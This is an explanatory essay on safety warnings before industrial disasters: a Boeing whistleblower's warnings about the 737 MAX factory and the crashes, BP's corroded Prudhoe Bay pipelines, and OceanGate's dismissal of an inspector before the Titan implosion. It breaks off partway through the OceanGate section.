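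Boeing's general counsel, Michael Luttig, called Pierson on January 7. In further calls that month with Luttig and his colleague Padraic Fennelly, Pierson asked Boeing to set up an independent team to study the production data and interview mechanics and front-line managers. He then heard nothing for two weeks. On February 7 he sent the lawyers a long email that made, by his own count, roughly 35 assertions about the factory.

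Fennelly replied a week later. He said he and his colleagues had gone through the concerns in detail with the senior leaders responsible for 737 production and quality, and that Boeing had seen nothing in its data to "suggest the existence of embedded quality or safety issues".

Pierson objected that these leaders had overseen the factory's decline. He also noted that the review had taken at most five business days, and asked whether anybody had talked to front-line employees. Both objections were reasonable, because Boeing had asked the people with the most to lose from a finding of poor quality to assess it, and Fennelly gave no sign that anyone else had been involved. On February 19 Pierson wrote to the board of directors, asking for an independent assessment and for confirmation by April 15 that it had taken place. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed 19 days later, before he had received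 an answer.

| Date | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2018 | Email to the 737 general manager | General assurances; the line keeps running |
| July 18, 2018 | Meeting with the general manager | Refusal to stop the line; promise to review overtime and defects |
| August 1, 2018 | Pierson retires | |
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air crash | |
| December 19, 2018 | Letter to the chief executive | General counsel telephones on January 7 |
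| February 7, 2019 | Email to Boeing's lawyers | Boeing reports no sign of a safety problem |
| February 19, 2019 | Letter to the board | None before the second crash |
| March 10, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash | |
| March 12, 2019 | Second letter to the board, saying he will contact the NTSB and FAA | |
| June 28, 2019 | Letter to the NTSB's chairman | NTSB replies that the matter is outside its role |
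| September 17, 2019 | Letters to the FAA administrator and the transportation secretary | FAA treats its letter as a hotline report; the Transportation Department does not reply |
| October 14 and November 5, 2019 | Two more letters to the FAA | FAA proposes a conversation but has not held one by December 11 |

Boeing therefore had nine months to act between Pierson's first email and the second crash. Pierson did not warn regulators before either crash, so nobody can fault them for failing to act on his concerns.

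### What the regulators did with his account

Pierson did not get an interview with the NTSB until June 26, 2019. The investigator who telephoned him had set aside about 15 minutes and was responsible only for the Ethiopian crash. Two days later Pierson's lawyer, Eric Havian, asked the NTSB's chairman to pass the material on to the investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The NTSB replied on August 6 that Pierson's concerns were "outside the scope" of its part in the two crash investigations.

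The NTSB had a limited role in the two investigations because Indonesia and Ethiopia were leading them. Its chairman had explained to Congress in May that the agency takes part in investigations abroad under an international convention (Sumwalt, 2019). Its limited role was a good reason to forward Pierson's documents to the investigators in charge, but he never received confirmation that anyone had.

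The FAA was a better place to send a complaint about the factory because it grants Boeing's production certificate. After the letter of September 17, one official left a voicemail, the hotline sent an automated acknowledgment, and another official emailed questions. Havian complained that Pierson had not called a hotline and was not reporting "one-off process deviations or product defects". The FAA's approach is understandable, since an inspector can check one wire on one aircraft much more easily than an allegation that a whole factory is under too much pressure. But Pierson had supplied a list of company records that would show how the factory was performing, and had offered to name witnesses. The Transportation Department's inspector general and the Justice Department both interviewed him.

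Pierson testified in public on December 11, 2019. Stephen Dickson, the FAA's new administrator, testified first, and several members of Congress asked him about the letters. In the hearing transcript (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020), Representative Sean Patrick Maloney asked whether the FAA had interviewed Pierson. Dickson could say only that the agency had contacted Pierson. He then promised that it would interview him and investigate the production problems at Renton.

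Earl Lawrence, head of the FAA's aircraft certification service, said the agency already had open investigations into production and had interviewed workers, but he couldn't say how many. Representative Mark Meadows pressed him to interview at least ten more line workers and report back within 60 days, and Lawrence agreed. Constantine Cannon later attributed the 60-day promise to Dickson, who had set no deadline for the Renton investigation.

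### How a false reading brought the aircraft down

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wings stall, meaning they lose lift. The 737 has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, and each sensor has a small vane that turns in the airflow.

Boeing added software to the MAX called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack appeared too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing designed it to act on a single sensor's reading. If that sensor gave a falsely steep reading, MCAS pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally, and it could do so again after the pilots had pulled the nose back up.

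Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with such a failure. Boeing and the FAA both assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within one second and respond within three. But a false reading also sets off other warnings. In a bulletin after the Lion Air crash, Boeing listed nine possible effects, including a shaking control column, disagreements between instruments and the loss of the autopilot. NTSB (2019), a report to the FAA, concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts would affect the pilots' response. The crews also lacked information about MCAS. DeFazio and Larsen wrote that Boeing officials had asked the FAA at least twice to keep it out of the flight manual or training materials.

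Within days of the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to the failure without naming MCAS. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the flaw. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. On February 13, 2019, an FAA manager and the MAX's chief project engineer met to discuss and sign the schedule for the fix.

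Fennelly sent Pierson his reassuring email the day after the meeting. The email was about production defects, and Fennelly may not have known about the meeting. But Boeing had just agreed on a timetable for fixing a dangerous flaw in the MAX that Pierson had not known about. That flaw turned a bad sensor reading into a dive. When a member of the House committee asked Dickson whether MCAS had interfered with the pilots' attempts to recover, he said that it had.

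Stopping the line in June 2018 would not have changed the software. A MAX built on schedule by rested mechanics would have had the same MCAS, which would have reacted the same way to a false sensor reading. In a letter to the chair of the NTSB, Pierson (2022) agreed that MCAS and the lack of pilot training "played major roles". He argues that the sensor had to fail first.

### Did the factory cause the false readings?

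Pierson's argument is mostly circumstantial. Angle-of-attack sensors have a long record of reliability, yet they gave false readings on two aircraft only months old. Both came from a factory that was having trouble with electrical wiring and testing. He inferred that a production defect might explain both failures, and he wanted investigators to examine the factory's records and interview the people who built the aircraft.

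Boeing called the link between factory conditions and the crashes "completely unfounded". It said that Pierson had never identified a particular defect, which is true of his 2018 emails, and that no investigating authority had found that those conditions contributed to the crashes. Boeing was confident that the NTSB and the other authorities were assessing "all potential causes", but the NTSB had already told Pierson that his concerns were outside its role, so the absence of such a finding carries less weight than it seems to.

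The best evidence about the Lion Air aircraft comes from the Indonesian final report of October 2019, which Havian quoted in his third letter to the FAA. Boeing had installed a sensor made by Rosemount Aerospace, now part of Collins Aerospace. Airline mechanics removed it the day before the crash. Investigators later had it tested, and it worked above about 60°C but not below. A loop of fine wire inside it had stuck to two insulators that expand at very different rates when heated, and repeated heating and cooling in service had broken the wire.

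This was a manufacturing defect, as Pierson suspected, but it was inside a component Boeing had bought. Even a well-rested mechanic at Renton could not have seen it. The sensor might have passed every test at the factory, because repeated heating and cooling in service broke the wire.

More importantly, that sensor was no longer on the aircraft when it crashed. According to Pierson, the Indonesian investigators found that its replacement was "miscalibrated and improperly installed". The false reading on the fatal flight therefore came from a part that Boeing had not installed at Renton. A weaker version of Pierson's claim still holds. A manufacturing defect was part of the chain of events, since the mechanics would probably not have replaced the original sensor if it had been working. But nothing in this evidence connects the defect to overtime or schedule pressure at Renton.

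Investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed on the Ethiopian aircraft. In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical problems that they said had existed since the aircraft's production. This is the strongest official support for Pierson's view. The NTSB rejected the finding and concluded that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. It said Ethiopia had left the evidence for this out of the report. A bird strike would explain a sudden failure just after takeoff without any defect in the aircraft. France's investigators also criticized the report, particularly its treatment of the crew's performance. Neither Ethiopia nor the NTSB was entirely disinterested. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB is, in Pierson's view, too dependent on Boeing and the FAA for technical help.

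The dates also weaken Pierson's case here. He told the committee that Boeing had installed and tested both aircraft's sensors in the summer of 2018. But according to his own exhibits, the Ethiopian aircraft first flew on October 30, the day after the Lion Air crash and three months after he retired. He had not seen the factory in the weeks before that flight. In his February 2019 email, he said he believed the problems were probably continuing, based on what Boeing had told investors.

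As further evidence, Pierson gave the committee a list of 13 other safety incidents on MAX aircraft. Together with the two crashes, he said, these involved 15 aircraft, or about one in every 25 that Boeing had delivered. The list is weaker than the total suggests:

- One Air Canada aircraft appears twice, so the number of aircraft is 14.
- Seven of the 13 incidents concerned an engine, which Boeing buys from another company.
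- Four involved aircraft that had first flown in 2017, before the backlog that he described.

Pierson acknowledged that he had not been able to compare the MAX with other aircraft. The FAA told the committee that 13 such reports were not unusual for that period and that none of the incidents had required it to order corrective action.

### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed through about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. It was missing the bolts that should have held it in place.

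The cause was a failure in production at Renton. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, had delivered it with damaged rivets next to the plug. Workers at Renton opened the plug so that a repair crew could reach the rivets, and nobody put the four bolts back. Boeing's procedure required a record of the removal, which would have prompted someone to check that the plug was secure, but nobody made one. In its 2025 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight to follow the procedure. It also criticized the FAA's oversight of the company.

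Pierson had described this kind of failure in June 2018, when he emailed Campbell to warn him about missed inspections and incomplete paperwork. The repair was also out-of-sequence work, which Pierson had said made mistakes more likely. But he sent the email more than five years before the accident, and he had not mentioned door plugs.

Pierson (2024), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, went further and told a Senate subcommittee that the same dangerous manufacturing conditions had led to both crashes and the door plug accident. The evidence is much stronger for the door plug than for the crashes. He also accused Boeing of a "criminal cover-up" over its claim to have no record of the plug's removal, and said he had personally given records of the hectic work on the aircraft to the FBI. Both statements about records could be accurate, because a factory can have many records of work on an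 aircraft but none of a door plug's removal.

After the accident, the FAA reviewed 89 aspects of production at Renton, and Boeing failed 33 of them, according to an unnamed source familiar with the review (Fortune, 2024). Stan Deal, who then ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told staff that most of the violations involved workers not following approved procedures. Assembly Magazine separately reported 97 alleged violations in the FAA's audit. The FAA also barred Boeing from expanding MAX production until quality improved. Employees were still under pressure that May, when only 47% of respondents to a company survey agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

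The FAA could have audited Boeing's production system sooner. In January 2023 Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for a special audit covering 11 areas of that system. The FAA replied in April, nine months before the accident (FAA, 2023), but did not start such an audit until she asked again in January 2024, according to her letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). No one can know whether an audit in 2023 would have caught the missing bolts on one aircraft, but it would have had a good chance of finding that workers were not following procedures.

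Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems in Wichita, warned about the quality of 737 fuselages before the accident. He said that in October 2022 he had reported wrongly drilled holes in the aft pressure bulkhead, the wall that seals the rear of the cabin. Spirit dismissed him in April 2023. He complained to the FAA about the company's quality managers and to the Labor Department about his dismissal, which he said was retaliation. In August 2023 Boeing and Spirit publicly acknowledged misdrilled holes in the bulkhead. Dean died after a short illness in the spring of 2024.

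He described a mistake made in Wichita on a different part of the aircraft from the Alaska Airlines door plug, whose bolts went missing at Renton. His warning is sometimes linked to the Alaska Airlines accident because Spirit also made that aircraft's fuselage. No employee is known to have warned anyone about that aircraft's door plug before it blew out.

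## BP in Alaska: pipeline workers who warned of corrosion

On March 2, 2006, a worker at Prudhoe Bay, an oil field on Alaska's North Slope, found crude oil leaking from a corroded pipeline. About 5,000 barrels had run out onto the tundra in the largest spill in the North Slope's history. In August, a small leak on a second line led BP, which ran the field, to announce that it would shut down all of Prudhoe Bay. The field was producing about 400,000 barrels a day, roughly 8% of US oil output.

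Workers had complained for years about maintenance at the field, and some said managers in the corrosion department intimidated people. BP knew about many of these complaints and had its own lawyers look into some. As with Pierson's emails about the Renton factory, it is much harder to show that the complaints described the failure that followed.

### How a slow pipeline corrodes

The wells at Prudhoe Bay bring up oil, gas and water together, and by 2006 they produced three barrels of water for every barrel of oil. Plants in the field separate the oil from the gas and water. The oil then flows through a wide pipe called a transit line to Pump Station 1, where the Trans-Alaska Pipeline begins. Both lines that leaked in 2006 were transit lines.

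Steel pipe corrodes from the inside only when water is present. Bill Hedges, BP's corrosion manager, explained the chemistry to state legislators that August, according to minutes published by the Alaska State Legislature (2006). Carbon dioxide dissolves in the water and forms a mild acid. Sediment shelters bacteria, whose byproducts can also attack the metal.

Oil in a transit line is supposed to contain very little water or sediment. The limit at Prudhoe Bay was 0.35%, or up to 700 barrels a day in a line carrying 200,000. Fast-moving oil carries the water and sediment along, but when the oil moves slowly, they sink and collect wherever the pipe dips, for example at a caribou crossing, a short buried stretch that lets the animals walk over the line.

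The transit lines went into service in 1977, when engineers expected them to carry far more oil than they did in 2006. Each probably carried at least 500,000 barrels a day at the field's peak, but only about 200,000 by 2006. Because the pipes were the same width, the oil was moving at about 40% of its earlier speed.

Operators control corrosion partly with inhibitor, a chemical that travels with the fluid and coats the inside of the pipe with a film one molecule thick. BP pumped about 3 million gallons of it a year into its Alaskan pipelines. Inhibitor works poorly under sediment because it may not reach the steel.

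Operators remove the sediment with a pig, a device that scrapes the inside of the pipe as the oil pushes it along. A smart pig carries magnetic or ultrasonic instruments that measure the pipe wall along its whole length. Alyeska, which operates the Trans-Alaska Pipeline for BP and other owners, ran a cleaning pig through that line every one to two weeks and a smart pig every three years.

BP relied mainly on two kinds of spot check for its transit lines. One uses coupons, strips of the same metal as the pipe. Staff insert them into the line and remove them a few months later to see how much metal the strips have lost. The other is ultrasonic testing, which measures the thickness of the pipe wall from outside. It is more accurate than a smart pig at a given point, but each test covers only one foot of pipe. To test a buried crossing, the inspector must dig up the pipe and remove its outer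 casing.

### Pipelines without a federal inspector

The US Department of Transportation regulates oil pipelines, but at the time it exempted many low-stress lines, which operate well below the pressure they can withstand. Alyeska's president, Kevin Hostler, told Congress that low stress meant roughly less than 20% of the design pressure. The transit lines were designed for 800 pounds per square inch and ran at about 80.

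The exemption covered lines that were becoming more likely to corrode. Their pressure was low because less oil was flowing, and the slower flow let water and sediment settle. The exemption had some logic, since low pressure puts less strain on a pipe and hardly anyone lives near the lines at Prudhoe Bay.

Federal pipeline rules did not apply to the transit lines, so a worker who suspected corrosion in one had no federal pipeline inspector to call. The pipeline whistleblower provision requires a worker to report a violation of those rules, which she might also have struggled to do. The Alaska Oil and Gas Conservation Commission had five inspectors, who mostly dealt with wells and with the meters that record oil as it changes owners.

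Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation was a better choice because it hired a private firm, Coffman Engineers, to review BP's corrosion program. But BP had designed the program and had much more information about the pipes than the department did.

On March 15, soon after the spill, the Department of Transportation took jurisdiction over the lines and ordered BP to clean them and run smart pigs through them. In July a House committee approved a bill requiring the department to regulate low-stress lines nationwide, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Low Pressure Liquid Pipelines* (2007). The department proposed its own rule in September, covering low-stress lines in environmentally sensitive areas. Representative John Dingell complained that this would leave about 4,300 miles of low-stress lines elsewhere unregulated.

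### The oil broker and the detectives

Chuck Hamel, an oil broker, became the Alaskan oil industry's best-known intermediary for North Slope workers who did not trust official channels. He passed their complaints to regulators, members of Congress and reporters. Around 1990 Alyeska hired a private security firm, Wackenhut, to identify his sources. Its investigators set up a fake environmental group to gain his trust. Congress held hearings on the operation, and Hamel sued.

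Alyeska, rather than BP's oil field business, ordered the surveillance long before the 2006 spills. But BP was one of Alyeska's owners, and workers at both companies belonged to the same small industry. They had learned that talking to an intermediary might not keep their names secret.

Fear of retaliation was still common in 2006. Joe Barton, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that some people his staff wanted to interview about the spills were reluctant to talk because they feared retribution across Alaska's oil industry. He promised to pursue anyone who retaliated against a witness. On a given day, about 200 of the roughly 225 people working on corrosion for BP were contractors. A contractor's employee could lose her position at the field without BP dismissing her, which may have made workers more cautious.

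### Complaints before the spill

Steve Marshall became president of BP's Alaskan subsidiary in September 2001. He said that when he arrived he found a number of allegations about maintenance backlogs, and that he started a weekly meeting to deal with them. State senator Kim Elton later asked him about press reports that BP had taken four years to fix a safety valve problem after a worker reported it. Marshall answered that BP looked into every allegation. He recalled more than 100 that had reached the company in letters from outside, and said employee safety committees had dealt with over 600 concerns in five or six years.

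These counts do not show how many complaints were accurate, how many concerned corrosion or how many BP resolved.

The first dispute over inspection methods concerned a 2001 draft report by Coffman Engineers, the state's contractor. The draft described smart pigging as the only technique that could show the full extent of internal and external corrosion. The final version was much less critical of BP. Susan Harvey, the state official in charge of the project, told congressional staff that the draft was extensively changed after she was removed from the project, and that she believed BP had pressed for her removal. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *BP's Pipeline Spills at Prudhoe Bay* (2006), the record of a hearing on September 7, 2006, includes these allegations.

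Marshall told the committee that he learned of the draft only after the March spill. He said BP then interviewed as many of the people involved as it could, though not all, and found no evidence of pressure. BP had objected, he said, because the engineers had reached some conclusions without all the relevant information. A more substantial defense came from Robert Malone, the head of BP America, who told a Senate committee in his *Written Testimony* (2006) that none of Coffman's reports specifically discussed the transit lines. When the engineers wrote about internal corrosion, they concentrated on the lines that carry oil, gas and water from the wells, where the risk was better known. In their 2004 report, they wrote that BP's program exceeded common industry practice.

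Coffman's draft therefore did not predict a leak in a transit line, but its point about smart pigs applied to any pipeline that BP was monitoring with spot checks. BP's own written procedures similarly recommended smart pigs to make sure that spot checks represented the condition of the whole line.

### Intimidation in the corrosion department

Richard Woollam managed BP's Corrosion, Inspection and Chemicals group, which was responsible for monitoring the pipelines at Prudhoe Bay. In early 2003 Marshall learned that employees were concerned about Woollam's behavior. The employees had raised their concerns with BP's safety committee and, at the same time, with an outside contact whom Marshall did not name.

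BP's law firm, Vinson & Elkins, investigated and delivered a report on October 20, 2004. Representative Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the September 7 hearing, said the lawyers had found intimidation and harassment by senior management in the corrosion group. He said this appeared to have discouraged workers from reporting health and safety issues.

The lawyers also wrote about a cut in monitoring. According to Stupak, BP had reduced the number of coupons by 25% for reasons that remained unclear. Representative Greg Walden, who chaired the hearing, said instead that in 2002 Woollam had begun a plan to reduce the staff of an important monitoring team by 25%. The two accounts may describe the same decision, since a smaller team would probably handle fewer coupons.

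The lawyers' report came more than a year and a half after the complaints of early 2003, and the spill came 16 months after the report. Marshall told the state legislators that BP had comprehensively investigated the harassment allegations and taken appropriate action, but he did not tell them what the action was. By September 2006, Woollam no longer ran the group.

In April 2005, six months after the lawyers' report, BP's internal auditors found that managers set the corrosion budget to keep the cost of producing each barrel flat, then decided what work they could afford. The auditors wrote that this was "driving behaviours counterproductive to ensuring integrity" and recommended working out what the pipelines needed before setting the budget.

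BP responded to the charge of cost-cutting by saying that it had budgeted $74 million for corrosion in 2006, 80% more than in 2001, even though production had fallen. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that spending kept falling, but it does not refute the auditors' criticism, because an aging field that produces more water each year may need spending to rise even faster. When Walden asked whether cost had kept BP from running smart pigs through the transit lines, Marshall said that a run did not cost a huge amount and that budget was not the issue.

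### Did anyone warn about the lines that leaked?

Marshall said he had reviewed as many documents as he could after the spills and found no earlier concern specific to the transit lines. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Walden said in his opening statement that there was evidence that employees had warned about the condition of these lines, but he did not quote one of the warnings.

State representative Harry Crawford gave the most pointed account. Years earlier, a friend of his had worked on the corrosion crew at ARCO, the oil company that ran the eastern half of Prudhoe Bay until BP bought it in 2000. Crawford said that ARCO had raised concerns about corrosion that did not get the attention they should have, and that his friend had told him a spill was only a matter of time. Crawford recalled this secondhand after the spill, without giving a date or naming a pipeline, so his account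 is weak evidence of what BP could have known.

The better-documented complaints concerned the people and methods BP used to find corrosion. They were still relevant to the spill because Woollam's group was responsible for detecting corrosion in both transit lines. Employees who fear their manager are less likely to argue for an inconvenient inspection, such as the first pig run in years. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an employee too afraid to object would have left no objection in the files.

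The cut in monitoring is easier to assess. A coupon measures corrosion only near where it sits, and BP's coupons in the transit lines consistently showed very little. Restoring the missing 25% would probably have produced more reassuring readings, so the pipe would probably still have leaked even if BP had acted on that complaint at once.

### Why BP thought the lines were sound

BP's managers believed that the serious corrosion was in the pipes that run from the wells to the separation plants, where carbon dioxide could eat away a quarter of an inch of steel a year if untreated. By the time oil reached the transit lines, the plants had removed most of the water, gas and sediment. BP therefore put most of its effort into the upstream pipes. It ran about 370 cleaning pigs a year on the North Slope, but none in the western transit line after 1998 and none in the eastern line after it took over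 from ARCO.

The measurements seemed to support this. When BP cleaned the western line in 1998, the pig brought out less than two cubic yards of solids from about ten miles of pipe. Marshall said the smart pig that followed had shown that the line was in good condition. BP read the coupons in the transit lines every quarter, and they always indicated a loss of less than 0.002 inches a year. Ultrasonic tests also suggested that corrosion was under control.

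| | Western transit line | Eastern transit line |
|---|---|---|
| Operator before 2000 | BP | ARCO |
| Last cleaning before the spills | 1998 | Early 1990s |
| Last smart pig before the spills | 1998 | 1992, without usable data |
| Leak discovered | March 2, 2006 | August 6, 2006 |
| Oil spilled | About 5,000 barrels | About 23 barrels |

The results of the 1998 smart pig run were more worrying than Marshall's summary suggested. BP's report on the March spill described moderate corrosion, with many places where the wall had lost 30% to 50% of its thickness. Marshall said these were separate pits along the bottom of the pipe and that the wall as a whole had not thinned. The smart pig also found six corroded spots inside one caribou crossing. The line leaked in 2006 at one of these spots, where the 1998 run had measured a 9% loss of wall thickness.

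A loss of 9% did not require an emergency repair in 1998. But the spot was in a buried section, so BP could not check it again from outside, and the company did not send another smart pig through the line for eight years. At BP's target rate of less than 0.002 inches a year, corrosion would have removed less than 0.016 inches of the wall in that time, but it went all the way through.

BP said its inspectors had been looking for small, scattered pits. According to Malone, the pits were about the size of a dime and 5 to 10 feet apart, and an inspection site only a few feet from one of them had shown no corrosion. He concluded that the pits were too far apart for the program to detect.

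This explanation is only partly convincing. If pits are 5 to 10 feet apart, a test of one randomly chosen foot of pipe has roughly a 10% to 20% chance of finding one, but a dozen such tests along a pitted stretch would find at least one pit at least about 70% of the time. BP's tests could have missed every pit through bad luck or because the tests were done in the wrong stretches. Either way, the weakness was foreseeable, since inspectors could not test the low, buried sections where water was most likely to settle.

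Conditions in the western line also changed after 1998. One of the plants feeding it, Gathering Center 2, began to handle a larger volume of viscous oil, a thick crude that brings up fine sand. According to BP's spill report, which Dingell quoted, the plant's output of this oil rose from about 1,500 barrels a day in January 2000 to a peak of just over 16,000. Marshall said the increase came mainly after 2004. At one point the plant accidentally released nearly 10,000 barrels of water into the transit line, and BP did not run a pig afterward to clear it out.

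Ultrasonic tests in 2004 and 2005 showed slightly more corrosion in the western line, so BP tested more often and, in the last quarter of 2005, ordered an internal inspection with a smart pig for the following summer. The pipe leaked a few months later, before the inspection took place. BP therefore had reason from its own tests to look inside the line, regardless of what its employees had said.

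### The eastern line and the August shutdown

BP knew much less about the eastern line. When ARCO cleaned it in the early 1990s, so much mineral scale came loose that it clogged the strainers at Pump Station 1. ARCO also ran a smart pig, and Hedges told the legislators that the data were "terrifying" and suggested that the entire pipe had corroded. ARCO then checked individual spots, found the steel in very good condition and decided that the tool was at fault. The tool was later withdrawn from the market.

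ARCO was probably right about the instrument, but that left the line without a reliable baseline. BP did not run a smart pig when it took over in 2000. It reasoned that the western line was about the same length, carried similar oil and had looked sound two years earlier, and some ultrasonic spot checks seemed to support this. Representative Peter DeFazio said he could not understand how BP had bought the field without inspecting it first.

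Some people told the House committee's investigators that BP had stopped pigging because it feared dislodging more debris. A pig might get stuck and block the line, or push enough sludge into the Trans-Alaska Pipeline to damage it. Marshall said he had found no evidence that this was BP's reason, and that he had first heard about the solids after the March spill. Others at the company may have known earlier, and he told Stupak that he could not speak for every level of the organization.

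Sediment delayed the inspections that the government ordered in March. BP had to estimate how much there was, and its first estimate was about ten times too high. Alyeska refused to let the debris into its pipeline, so the two companies had to arrange other places to put it. The Justice Department, which had opened a criminal investigation, also wanted part of the failed western line preserved as evidence. In June, BP asked the Department of Transportation to relax the order.

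Meanwhile, BP was telling Congress that the corrosion behind the March leak was an anomaly. Barton said BP had repeatedly assured him and his staff of this. BP ran a smart pig through part of the eastern line in late July and got the results on August 4. They showed 16 defects at 12 locations, where the wall had lost 70% to 81% of its thickness. Inspectors checking these spots on August 6 found oil-stained insulation and then a leak.

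BP announced that day that it would shut down the whole field. Marshall said the company had lost confidence in its ability to predict the pipes' condition. After hundreds more ultrasonic tests, BP decided to keep the western side running at about 200,000 barrels a day. The eastern side stayed closed for the time being.

The August results also weakened BP's first explanation for the March spill, which was that viscous oil and other changes on the western side had caused it. Those changes had not affected the eastern side, yet the pits there followed a similar pattern. Corrosion in both lines was worst where the oil moved most slowly. Malone acknowledged in September that BP had drawn its conclusions too early.

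### Hearings and penalties

Woollam appeared before the House subcommittee on September 7, 2006. Walden asked him when he had learned that the failure to pig the transit lines put them at high risk. Woollam declined to answer any questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, and Walden excused him. His refusal is not evidence of wrongdoing, since a federal criminal investigation was under way and he said he was following his lawyer's advice. But the subcommittee did not hear an explanation of the group's decisions that day from the manager who knew most about them.

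Marshall and Malone did testify. Marshall conceded that more pigging would have helped and that the run BP had planned for 2006 was too late. BP promised to replace 16 miles of transit line at a cost of more than $150 million. The new pipes would be narrower, so the oil would move faster and carry water and sediment with it. BP also committed to regular cleaning, which Alyeska was already doing on its own pipeline.

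Alaska's attorney general, David Marquez, had outlined the state's options in August. To convict BP, the state would have to prove criminal negligence, and even then the offense would be a misdemeanor, because under state law only spills of at least 10,000 barrels could be felonies. The civil penalty started at $8 a gallon. For 5,000 barrels that comes to about $1.7 million, or nearly $7 million if a court found gross negligence.

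Those sums were small compared with what the shutdown could cost the state, which depends on oil for much of its revenue. Alaska's revenue commissioner, Bill Corbus, estimated the loss for the fiscal year at $460 million if production recovered by the end of December and oil prices matched the state's forecast. If half of Prudhoe Bay stayed closed and prices remained high, the loss could reach $2 billion. Marquez said the state might be able to claim lost revenue from BP, but the amount would be hard to calculate. The oil was still in the ground, and the state would collect royalties and taxes on it when BP produced it.

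In 2007 BP's Alaskan subsidiary pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor under the federal Clean Water Act. In 2011 it settled a federal civil lawsuit over the spills.

### BP appoints an ombudsman

Before the September hearings, Malone created the post of ombudsman to look into workers' safety concerns and see that BP resolved them. He appointed Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge, and asked him to review every allegation North Slope workers had made since 2000.

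Workers could already report concerns to their managers, the safety committees, two telephone lines or an anonymous website, and Malone thought that most concerns had reached the company through these channels. He wrote that the problem was sometimes the company's "responsiveness." Another telephone line would not have solved that problem. Sporkin's review of old complaints was more promising because someone outside the Alaskan subsidiary would check what its managers had done about each one.

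Sporkin reported directly to Malone, so he could bypass the managers in Alaska, including those whom workers had accused of intimidation. But unlike a regulator, his office depended on BP's leadership for its authority and existence, and BP later closed it.

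## OceanGate: a safety complaint five years before the Titan submersible imploded

On June 18, 2023, the submersible *Titan* imploded on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. The pilot was Stockton Rush, founder and chief executive of OceanGate, the company near Seattle that built and operated the *Titan*. In January 2018 David Lochridge, then OceanGate's director of marine operations, had refused to authorize crewed dives until someone scanned the hull for flaws. Rush fired him. Lochridge complained to OSHA, and OceanGate sued him.

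A Marine Board of Investigation, the Coast Guard's most formal kind of inquiry, held public hearings in September 2024. It released its findings on August 5, 2025, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The Board also published Lochridge's inspection report, OSHA's emails about his case and a redacted transcript of the meeting that ended in his dismissal. Readers can therefore see Lochridge's warnings in his own words, while most of the warnings about BP's pipelines survive only in other people's summaries.

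### Why carbon fiber was a new risk

OceanGate designed *Titan* to reach 4,000 meters, where the water pressure is about 5,800 pounds per square inch (psi), some 400 times the air pressure at sea level. Builders of deep submersibles have usually used steel or titanium, and engineers have decades of data on how those metals wear out. *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fiber cylinder 100 inches long and five feet across, with walls five inches thick and a titanium dome at each end. Carbon fiber is light, so a submersible made of it needs less flotation and can carry more people.

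Carbon fiber composite consists of layers of fiber held together by resin. Manufacturing can leave voids in the resin or delaminations, where layers have separated. Each dive squeezes the hull and each ascent releases it, and a flaw can grow a little every time. Titanium and carbon fiber also compress by different amounts, which strains the glue between them. A hull can therefore survive one dive to full depth and fail at the same depth months later. Nobody can see damage inside a five-inch wall by looking at its surface.

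Outsiders usually check for such problems through classification. A classification society is an independent organization that publishes technical rules for vessels. Its engineers review the drawings and calculations, inspect the vessel during construction, watch the pressure tests and return periodically to check for wear. For a submersible, they would want evidence that the hull, viewport and seals could withstand repeated dives to the intended depth, with a safety margin. *Titan* would have been hard to classify because the established rules mostly covered metal hulls. OceanGate would have had to supply new evidence, probably by testing several hulls to destruction, which would have been very expensive for a small company.

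No law required OceanGate to do this. In its lawsuit against Lochridge, the company said that a Bahamian entity would own *Titan* and that the vessel would be registered in the Bahamas and operate only outside US territorial waters. It signed up paying customers as "mission specialists" rather than passengers. US Coast Guard records list *Antipodes*, an earlier OceanGate submersible, as an oceanographic research ship, a category with lighter rules than passenger vessels. The Board concluded that OceanGate had exploited regulatory gaps and confusion, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

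### The inspection report

Lochridge, a British submersible pilot and diver, began working for OceanGate in 2015. He had been raising problems with *Titan* for some time when Rush asked him to inspect it in January 2018, according to BBC News' *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. His January 18 report, OceanGate (2018), covers 34 components, and he signed off on nine of them.

Lochridge could not inspect the outside of the carbon-fiber hull because the engineering department had already covered it with a protective coating. He did have the end pieces that the manufacturer had cut off after winding the cylinder. These had visible voids and delaminations, and light shone through one piece. He acknowledged that manufacturers expect some voids at the ends, but warned that repeated changes in pressure could cause fatigue between the layers, especially if the hull itself had flaws. He also noted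 that no known carbon-hulled vehicle had faced such pressures.

He asked for non-destructive testing, which examines the inside of a material without cutting it, for instance with ultrasound. He wanted it done before anyone dived in *Titan*, partly to give OceanGate a baseline for comparison after later dives. He also asked for the glue between the carbon fiber and the titanium ring at each end to be tested this way, since workers had glued the rings on before he could see the surfaces.

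His other findings ranged from serious to routine:

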